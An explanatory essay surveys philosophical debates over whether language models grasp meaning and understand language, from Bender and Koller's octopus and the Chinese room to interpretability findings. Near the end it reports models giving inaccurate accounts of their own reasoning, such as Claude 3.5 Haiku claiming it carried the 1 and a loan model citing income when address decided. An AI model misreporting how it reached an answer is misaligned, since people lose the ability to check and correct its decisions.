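The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A used similar words. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and it also couldn't identify a coconut if someone put one in front of it.

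The story supports premise 3. It stipulates premise 2, since the octopus receives only signals. It also assumes premise 1, because it treats the octopus's inability to find a coconut as a failure to grasp what "coconut" means.

In a second example, a model trains on all the correct Java code on the website GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Bender and Koller say that nothing in the code's form shows how to do this. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. A system built to recognize these tests would have partial grounding.

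Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus's replies would eventually diverge from a person's, however much text it had seen, because people keep finding new things to say. When they prompted GPT-2 with the bear emergency in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" But by 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted, models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. They therefore retell the story with an octopus whose deception A may never discover. One can still insist that its messages mean nothing, but its failures no longer support that conclusion, so the argument has to rely more on the definition of meaning in premise 1.

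Premise 3 is too strong, because data can carry information about things that don't appear in it. Othello-GPT inferred a board from lists of moves. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives the example of inferring gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained without zinc ions but often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Text might reveal people's concepts and intentions in the same way, since these produced the text.

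A weaker version of the premise survives this objection, namely that text alone doesn't determine which things its words stand for. Suppose you find a map with dots and distances but no labels. You could learn its structure perfectly and still not know which country it shows, or whether the dots are towns or stars. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point, that some mapping between two sets of things is trivially easy to find. Matching structure therefore isn't enough to make a model's internal states about colours or cities.

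### What "stochastic parrot" means

Bender is better known for the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase describes a system that strings together pieces of language from its training data based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

In May 2026 Bender wrote that the phrase is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis, and pointed to the 2020 paper for the argument. People often treat the phrase as a theory that a sufficiently impressive model would refute. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender, also discusses the phrase as a metaphor and how it has shaped public debate.

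Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explains that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was meant to expose a mistake. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models are intelligent because they produce it. Mitchell is right that this doesn't follow, but that doesn't show that the models lack intelligence.

If "parrot" suggested only recitation, the new mathematical proofs of 2026 would show that the description is no longer accurate. The claim that a model works "without any reference to meaning" is harder to test, because it depends on what meaning is and on whether something like the 2020 argument succeeds.

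### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill reject premise 1. They argue that many words, such as "justice" and "wit", are meaningful without standing for anything one could point to. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion, although none exists.

Even for ordinary objects, they say, reference often isn't what matters most. A country could have postage stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see or stamps that exist only online. They would still be stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", which philosophers call the word's conceptual role. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

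On this view, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to send them already has part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have all of it. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, relevant to some words and not to others. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, just as people lacked part of the concept of water before they knew it was H₂O, though the word "water" already had meaning for them. They also conclude that nobody can tell what a model means from its training data or architecture, because meaning depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another.

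The examples of abstract words don't directly counter Bender and Koller's argument. Their definition of meaning concerns communicative intents, which they explicitly allow to be about bank accounts or purely hypothetical worlds. "Justice" can therefore relate to something outside language without naming a physical object. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intentions separately, saying that a model's words express internal states that have conceptual roles, and that in this sense the model intends what it writes. That reply works only if one already accepts their theory.

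Conceptual roles also don't determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same conclusions from the word "water". Yet their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is only one part of meaning, but the weaker version of premise 3 is about reference.

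Millière and Buckner list further problems. Ned Block, who developed the theory, counted connections to sensory input and behaviour as part of a concept's role, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise notes that even theories based on inference need some contact with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". Another problem is that if every connection contributes to meaning, changing one belief might change the meaning of every word. Finally, statistical associations vary only in strength and can't be valid or invalid as inferences can, so it isn't clear that learning them amounts to learning inferential roles.

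The theory works best for words like "and" and "or", which don't refer to objects. To know what "and" means is to know that "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that text may be enough to learn such words. If so, this refutes the claim that no meaning can be learned from text, but it doesn't show that text is enough to learn words for objects, such as "coconut".

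### Reference through other people's words

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) challenge premise 2 instead. They argue that a model's training data are forms with a history, not just forms.

Ants at a picnic might happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they wouldn't have said anything about anyone. If your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words, he has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

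Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. But he picked up the name from other people, whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. This explanation is the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s. It also explains how people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to talk about elms. They rely on a community in which some people can tell the two trees apart.

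A language model that has processed the same false sentence may be in Luke's position. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the name. They don't claim to settle this, but they think a chatbot looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They note that whether a model's words relate to the world is a different question from Bender and Koller's, which is whether the model can learn how words relate to the world. The octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus wouldn't recognize one.

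The main objection is that it isn't obvious a model can have the intentions needed to refer to someone by name. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), quote Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If you name your cat "Peano" after hearing about the mathematician, you have the right causal connection to him, but you aren't talking about him when you call the cat.

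Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the necessary intention must be very modest, since children refer to things successfully without being able to explain reference or speech communities. An implicit intention to use a word as others do may be enough. They leave open whether models have even that intention, and mention the philosopher Gary Ostertag, who has argued that models do not.

Millière and Buckner describe two proposals by other philosophers that try to do without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, as it seems to when people use a name involuntarily. If so, the case of the cat needs a different explanation, perhaps that the owner deliberately gave the name a new use.

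Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare models to photocopiers. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though nobody intended to make the copy. They call this derivative meaning.

It is harder to see how a completely new sentence could inherit its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words at random from a library. Each word may refer to something, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sequence would be an accident, like sand blown into the shape of a sentence. A second program takes a real sentence and replaces the names. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman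 and Mahowald argue that much of the new text from language models gets its meaning in a similar way, from both the words and the higher-level patterns in the training data.

This is probably the easiest way to defend the claim that models produce meaningful text. But it gives their output only the kind of meaning that a book has, which does not require the book to understand its text.

### Learning from what is true

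Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the stronger claim that some internal states of language models are about the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They draw on theories of how brain states represent things and set two conditions for this.

The first is that the state carries information about the thing it represents, possibly through a long chain of causes. Text can provide such a chain because the people who write it live in the world. Most people have also never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others.

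The second condition is a history that gives the state a function. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system because they respond to edges, so a neuron of this kind that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent anything because it has no such function.

Next-token prediction seems to test a model only against text, since the prediction either matches the next token or doesn't. Post-training adds another test when people rank a model's answers for truthfulness, because the ranking of an answer about uranium depends on facts about uranium. Training therefore preserves internal states that help the model get such facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and misrepresent it when they lead the model to make mistakes. They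 stress that this doesn't show that the model understands anything.

Bender and Koller could accept much of this reply. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and say their argument doesn't cover training data that specify more than form. A chatbot also trained on human judgements is no longer a language model in their sense, so their 2020 argument could be sound and still not apply to the systems most people use.

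It is less certain that post-training selects for truth. People reward answers they believe to be true, so if they all share a mistake, training rewards the mistake. The function of the model's states may be to track human opinion. Philosophers know a similar problem from biology, where a frog snaps at flies and sometimes at bees, and its brain state might represent only flies or might represent both flies and bees. A defender can say that human opinions about uranium are mostly reliable because people have contact with the world, and that this is why matching them is useful. When a program checks the answers, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but such tasks are mostly in mathematics and code.

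Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their paper on the Brains Blog after its final version appeared in 2026, and two readers objected to the general approach. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes make no difference in principle. His objection doesn't apply to the paper, which makes no claim about understanding. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, whose internal states people also tune because those states guide successful behaviour. This objection is more serious, because if the controller's states have meaning too, this kind of meaning is very common, and we learn little about a model by finding that it has it. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that connection to the world is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that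 the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models without post-training. They think prediction alone may be enough in closed domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

### A name the model invents

Suppose a model draws a castle out of keyboard characters, names the left tower "Brindlemoor", and later writes, correctly, that Brindlemoor has no windows. The name seems to refer to the tower, but no person ever used it for that tower, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

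Conceptual-role theory has no trouble with such cases. "Brindlemoor" has a role as soon as the model connects it with "tower", "left" and "windows".

The causal theory has more difficulty. A chain of reference has to start with someone naming the thing, which normally takes an intention. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have one. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. If that is right, successful naming is evidence that models have intentions. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept that models behave this way but deny the conclusion. Millière and Buckner report Pepp's proposal that a model might instead have a more basic ability to keep a particular object in mind, without any beliefs about it.

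This particular tower didn't exist during training, so the account based on post-training can't rest on a history of selection for it. The account works only if training selected a general ability to keep track of whatever a conversation is about. That is plausible for an assistant, since people prefer answers that get such details right.

The castle is also an unusually easy case because it consists of characters in the model's own context window. The model has access to the thing it has named, while the octopus had no access to coconuts. Success with drawn towers therefore doesn't show that a model could do the same with a mountain it knows only from descriptions.

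### Adding pictures

Most leading models now train on images as well as text. Bender and Koller anticipated this and imagined a model trained on large collections of text and photos, with nothing to connect the two. They thought that if someone showed this model a photo of a dog with the caption "What a cute dog!" and asked which part was cute, it would have no way to tell. But they accept that a model could learn some meaning if its training data pair pictures with words. In May 2026 Bender wrote that models trained on images and text may meet the definition in a very thin way.

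"Thin" is a reasonable word for it on their definition, because a caption connects "dog" with a pattern of pixels but gives little indication of why anyone would mention the dog. Bender and Koller point to research showing that toddlers learn the name of an object from someone who is looking at it with them, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen.

Experiments suggest that models can learn from text alone much of what they could learn from pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a test in which GPT-3 saw a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes, such as "red" with (255, 0, 0), and then produced good codes for other colour words. Another study compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A simple linear mapping could translate between their internal representations, and larger models had more similar representations. In a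 third study, a linear mapping from an image model into a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions.

Both sides can cite these results. The models had evidently learned much of the structure of colours and visible objects from text, as Piantadosi and Hill would expect. But the researchers still had to supply the colour codes or fit the mapping, so something was missing, as Bender and Koller would expect. What was missing may have been much less than the octopus story suggests.

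Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model to the world. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "dog" with the sight of dogs, the sound of barking and the movements of stroking one. But it would still be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text. They concede that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does. But if prediction gives a text-only model no function beyond matching text, it is hard to see why it would give this network one beyond matching recordings.

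They apply the same test to robots. Attaching a language model to a mechanical body to translate instructions into commands doesn't by itself change what the model's states are about. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are different because they train on images, language, body position and movement together, and training favours internal states that lead to successful actions. If such a robot reliably fetched a coconut on request, it would pass the test the octopus failed. To satisfy Bender and Koller's full definition, it would also have to work out what the person wanted the coconut for.

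## What it would take to say that a model understands

A robot that reliably fetches a coconut on request has connected the word with the object. Whether it also understands the request depends on what understanding is. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) found researchers divided over whether language models understand language. One camp pointed to the models' fluent text and high scores on tests of reading and common sense. The other replied that models learn the form of language without any experience of what it describes, so a model can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having been tickled.

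Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding is based on concepts, by which they mean mental models of cause and effect. Concepts let people generalize from little data, explain what they know and work out what would happen if things were different. In 2022 they saw only "limited sparks" of these abilities in language models. But they suggest that statistical correlations on an enormous scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. As *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, their survey doesn't define understanding or say how to test for it.

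### What counts as understanding

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who says a system understands something should specify which system, what it understands, and in what sense. For example, "GPT-4 understands logic problems" could be about the trained network alone, the network with internet access, or the network with a person guiding it step by step.

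They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements for certain times and returns the stored distance. EQUATION calculates $d = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding consists of doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But if the test is only evidence of understanding, EQUATION may understand them better, because it represents how distance depends on time.

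On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do certain things, such as make predictions, use a word appropriately or say what would happen if conditions changed. This account can still favour EQUATION, since LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that isn't in its table. The relevant evidence is reliable performance on varied problems, including unfamiliar ones. The difficulty is deciding how much ability to infer from a limited set of tests, since a program that perfectly predicts falls in a vacuum may be unable to predict how a feather falls through air.

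On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system. Probes and interventions provide more direct evidence about that than test scores do. Defenders of this account have to say which internal properties matter. They also have to address cases like a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravity but who keeps misapplying it, since most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

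Either account can also require the right kind of history. Suppose a therapy chatbot has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. Another patient called Alex, whom the chatbot has never talked to, is so similar that the same conversations with them would have left the chatbot in exactly the same state. If the chatbot understands only the first Alex, the reason must be its history. Having a body that acts in the world is one way to get the right kind of history.

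Understanding may also require experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she is using the word incorrectly.

Another view ties understanding to being answerable for what one says. Someone who makes a claim can be asked for reasons, has to accept what follows from it, and should withdraw it if it proves false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to morality. It concludes that if moral competence requires responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. It adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of its own.

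A model can give reasons and retract a mistake during a conversation, but we don't hold it responsible for the mistake as we would a person. Responsibility seems too strict a test of understanding, though, because a young child can understand a sentence before anyone would hold the child to a promise.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could answer such questions using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

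Searle asks what it would be like to do what the program does:

1. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers.
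5. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has done everything the program does, running the program can't be enough for understanding.

Searle denies that anything understands solely because it runs the right program. He still thinks that machines can understand, because he regards human beings as machines. He also allows that an artificial machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as the brain.

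According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rule books and the paper he uses for calculations, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain symbol means "hamburger". He adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that stomachs understand, since digestion can be described as information processing too.

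However, a process inside a person can have abilities that the person lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cites the philosopher Jack Copeland's example that when we catch a cricket ball, parts of our brains solve equations that most of us couldn't solve ourselves. Others suggest that the memorized program would be like a second person in the same head. If someone asked in Chinese "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer wouldn't describe the operator's breakfast.

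These objections show only that the man's ignorance isn't enough to prove that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the room still need a reason to think it does, and Searle can fairly say that good answers don't provide one without further argument.

People who give the robot reply accept that the room lacks understanding and propose connecting the computer to cameras, arms and legs. Searle then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong link between a computer and the world, and that some other link might work. Still, anyone who gives the robot reply has conceded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

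### Is a trained network like the rule book?

A transformer's instructions are to multiply, add and apply a few simple functions, and they are the same for every language. It has no rules like the room's for matching one Chinese symbol with another. What it has learned about Chinese is in its weights. These come from training, whereas Schank's group built their program and its database by hand.

Some philosophers think this difference matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but argued that it computes in the wrong way. They think the brain transforms vectors instead of manipulating symbols by rules. Andy Clark likewise accepted the argument against Schank's program but not against neural networks.

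Searle had considered a similar objection. He imagined a man operating water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. A person could also run a transformer by hand, and would learn no Chinese by doing so. For GPT-3, one token requires about 350 billion arithmetic operations, which would take about 11,000 years at one operation per second.

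A network's weights therefore don't exempt it from the argument, which is meant to apply to any computation. But the argument becomes less convincing, because it now depends more heavily on the intuition that pipes or arithmetic can't understand anything. The Churchlands compare trusting this intuition to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet is moving far too slowly to produce visible light. Our intuitions about a calculation that takes 11,000 years per token may be just as unreliable.

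Searle would reply that a network's vectors are only numbers, and that any meaning they seem to have comes from the people who interpret them. To assess that reply, we need a theory of what makes an internal state be about something, which the Chinese room doesn't provide. The Chinese room is a good argument against inferring understanding from fluent answers alone, but it doesn't show that a network with a particular internal organization and history lacks understanding.

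### Understanding is not the same as consciousness

In later work Searle said his conclusion was also about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this. Someone could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot has experiences like a dog's without understanding language.

The feeling of understanding is also unreliable in people, who often have it when they don't understand. The encyclopedia gives an imaginary case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You experience hearing "10 and 14", but you answer "12" because the rest of your processing works normally. It isn't clear that the odd experience means you failed to understand the question.

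Experience may matter more for understanding some subjects than others. Plausibly, you can't fully understand another person's grief without some idea of how grief feels. But Chen and colleagues point out that experience might be necessary only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps you can't form an adequate idea of love without having felt it, but the understanding consists of the idea and not the feeling.

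If a model understands tax law, it doesn't follow that the model feels anything, so proof that it feels nothing would not show that it fails to understand tax law. This holds unless one has already adopted an account of understanding that requires experience.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with two students. One passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, while the other knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

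The language model BERT once did almost as well as people on a reasoning test by relying on cues in the wording. The test, which Mitchell and Krakauer describe, presents an argument and asks which of two statements fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct statement. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing.

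Like the anxious student, a model can perform below its competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a test of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. On such a test, a base model may fail to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This helps separate knowledge from the ability to follow instructions. But a model can also get the probabilities right by using a shortcut, so they don't reveal competence directly.

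Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction in both directions for people, but almost always use it to discount success when they study models. Comparisons can also be unfair when human participants get instructions and practice questions that the models don't. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring people's mistakes.

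Excusing every failure as a performance error is also risky, because no test could then show that a model lacks an ability. Anyone who excuses a failure should identify what got in the way and predict that the model will succeed without it. Claude Opus 5's failure to reject impossible steel beams can be excused on these terms, since the model rejected every impossible design when that was the only thing it had to decide.

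### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz make the most detailed attempt to connect an account of understanding with what researchers have found inside models. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what is connected.

A model has conceptual understanding of a thing if it has an internal state that connects different descriptions or appearances of that thing, is specific to it, and affects what the model does. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and seems to represent transport infrastructure. Another study found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages and to the colon in ":)". The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was specific to the bridge and affected what the model did.

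**States of the world.** At the next tier, a model connects concepts to form facts, such as "Marie Curie was a physicist." It may also update these facts as a situation changes, as Othello-GPT does with its internal representation of the board.

**Principles.** At the highest tier, a model finds a rule that unifies many facts. The main example is the small network that replaced memorized modular sums with a general method based on angles.

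A large model keeps using the lower-tier mechanisms as it develops higher-tier ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe it as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sports in general, the name separately activates basketball, and the combination produces the answer. Beckmann and Queloz also cite an experiment that removed the parts of models' weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The models became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

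People also use shortcuts. But according to Beckmann and Queloz, people can override them and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles, whereas models have no comparable drive towards simplicity. So even if researchers find a good general mechanism in a model, cruder ones may determine its answer.

One objection they discuss is that a researcher can find jet streams in a climate simulation, but we wouldn't say that the simulation understands jet streams. Why should it be different for an Othello board inside a network? They reply that the board is easy to read from the network's vectors, that its internal layout resembles the real board, and that changing it changes the network's moves. The last point is the strongest, but it doesn't fully separate the two cases, because changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the predicted weather.

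The highest tier may also be too easy to reach. A pocket calculator applies a general rule for addition, yet few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the modular addition network, unlike the calculator, learned its rule from examples. But then internal organization isn't enough, and their account also needs a condition about how a system acquired its rule. The network also can't count objects or compare two quantities, and we would expect someone who understands numbers to be able to do both.

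Their contrast with people may be too flattering to people. They illustrate the human search for simplicity by quoting Einstein on the aims of science, but someone adding up a restaurant bill may well round some numbers, remember a few sums and check the last digit. A fair comparison would look at ordinary people doing ordinary tasks.

Finally, the circuits that Beckmann and Queloz describe formed during training and stayed fixed afterwards. They call this crystallized understanding, as opposed to the fluid understanding needed to discover a new principle while solving a problem, which they say is usually harder for models. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 suggest that models are now capable of much more fluid understanding than their examples show, at least in mathematics.

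### A model that adds correctly but explains it wrongly

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit, but says that it carried the 1. The accounts lead to different verdicts:

| Account | Does Haiku understand addition? | Does the wrong explanation matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, flexible performance | Yes, if it also adds correctly in varied and unfamiliar problems | Only if understanding addition includes describing one's own method |
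| The right internal organization | Partly, if its overlapping rules of thumb capture enough of how addition works | No, because tracing shows the actual method |
| Three tiers (Beckmann and Queloz) | Partly, because general mechanisms work alongside cruder ones | Not directly, but it hides which mechanisms produced the answer |
| The right history | Possibly, since it learned from sums and explanations that people wrote | Only if the explanation must come from the same learning as the skill |
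| Experience or embodied life | No, if it has never experienced or handled quantities | No, because a correct explanation wouldn't supply the experience |
| Answerability | Doubtful, because the method it cites is not the one it used | Yes, this is the most serious problem |
| The Chinese room (Searle) | Not just by running a program | No, because a program could also produce a correct explanation |

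Some of this disagreement disappears if we say exactly what Haiku is supposed to understand. It can add the two numbers and explain a correct method for adding them, which is to carry the 1. But it wrongly describes how it added them itself. Similarly, people can catch a cricket ball without being able to describe how their brains calculate its path.

### What depends on the answer

We often use the word "understand" to predict what someone will do next. If law graduates pass the bar exam, we expect them to handle legal problems that weren't on it, because the knowledge needed to pass usually comes with wider abilities. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 can score in the top 10% on the exam. But it has no experience of legal practice, and its score may not reflect the ability to generalize that the exam measures in people, so the same score can justify less confidence in a model than in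 a graduate.

Evidence that a model uses a general method internally can support the prediction that it should succeed on inputs it has never seen, provided the method also controls the answer on those inputs. GPT-2's circuit for syllogisms was sufficient when the terms were letters, but not when the premises were false statements about the world. Before relying on a model, developers need to test it under the conditions in which people will use it, including unusual ones.

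Which sense of "understanding" matters also depends on what the model is used for. Two people could agree on every fact about a therapy chatbot and still disagree about whether it understands anxiety, because one cares about its results and the other thinks understanding requires having felt anxious. More test results wouldn't resolve this disagreement, and Chen and colleagues point out that it could affect whether people consider it acceptable to use the chatbot.

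Whether we can rely on a model's explanation depends on what we need it for. If we want a reason to accept the answer, we can often check the explanation without knowing where it came from. Carrying the 1 does give 95, and a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. But if a model recommends rejecting a loan application, we may need to know what influenced the recommendation. The model might cite the applicant's income when the decisive factor was the applicant's address.

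Asking a model whether it understands is not enough to settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, then agreed that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense", without mentioning the contradiction.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invented explanations. The researchers therefore inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and checked whether the models reported them. The models sometimes noticed an inserted concept and identified it correctly, so their reports about themselves aren't always invented. For the loan application, a more direct check would be to change only the address and see whether the recommendation changes.
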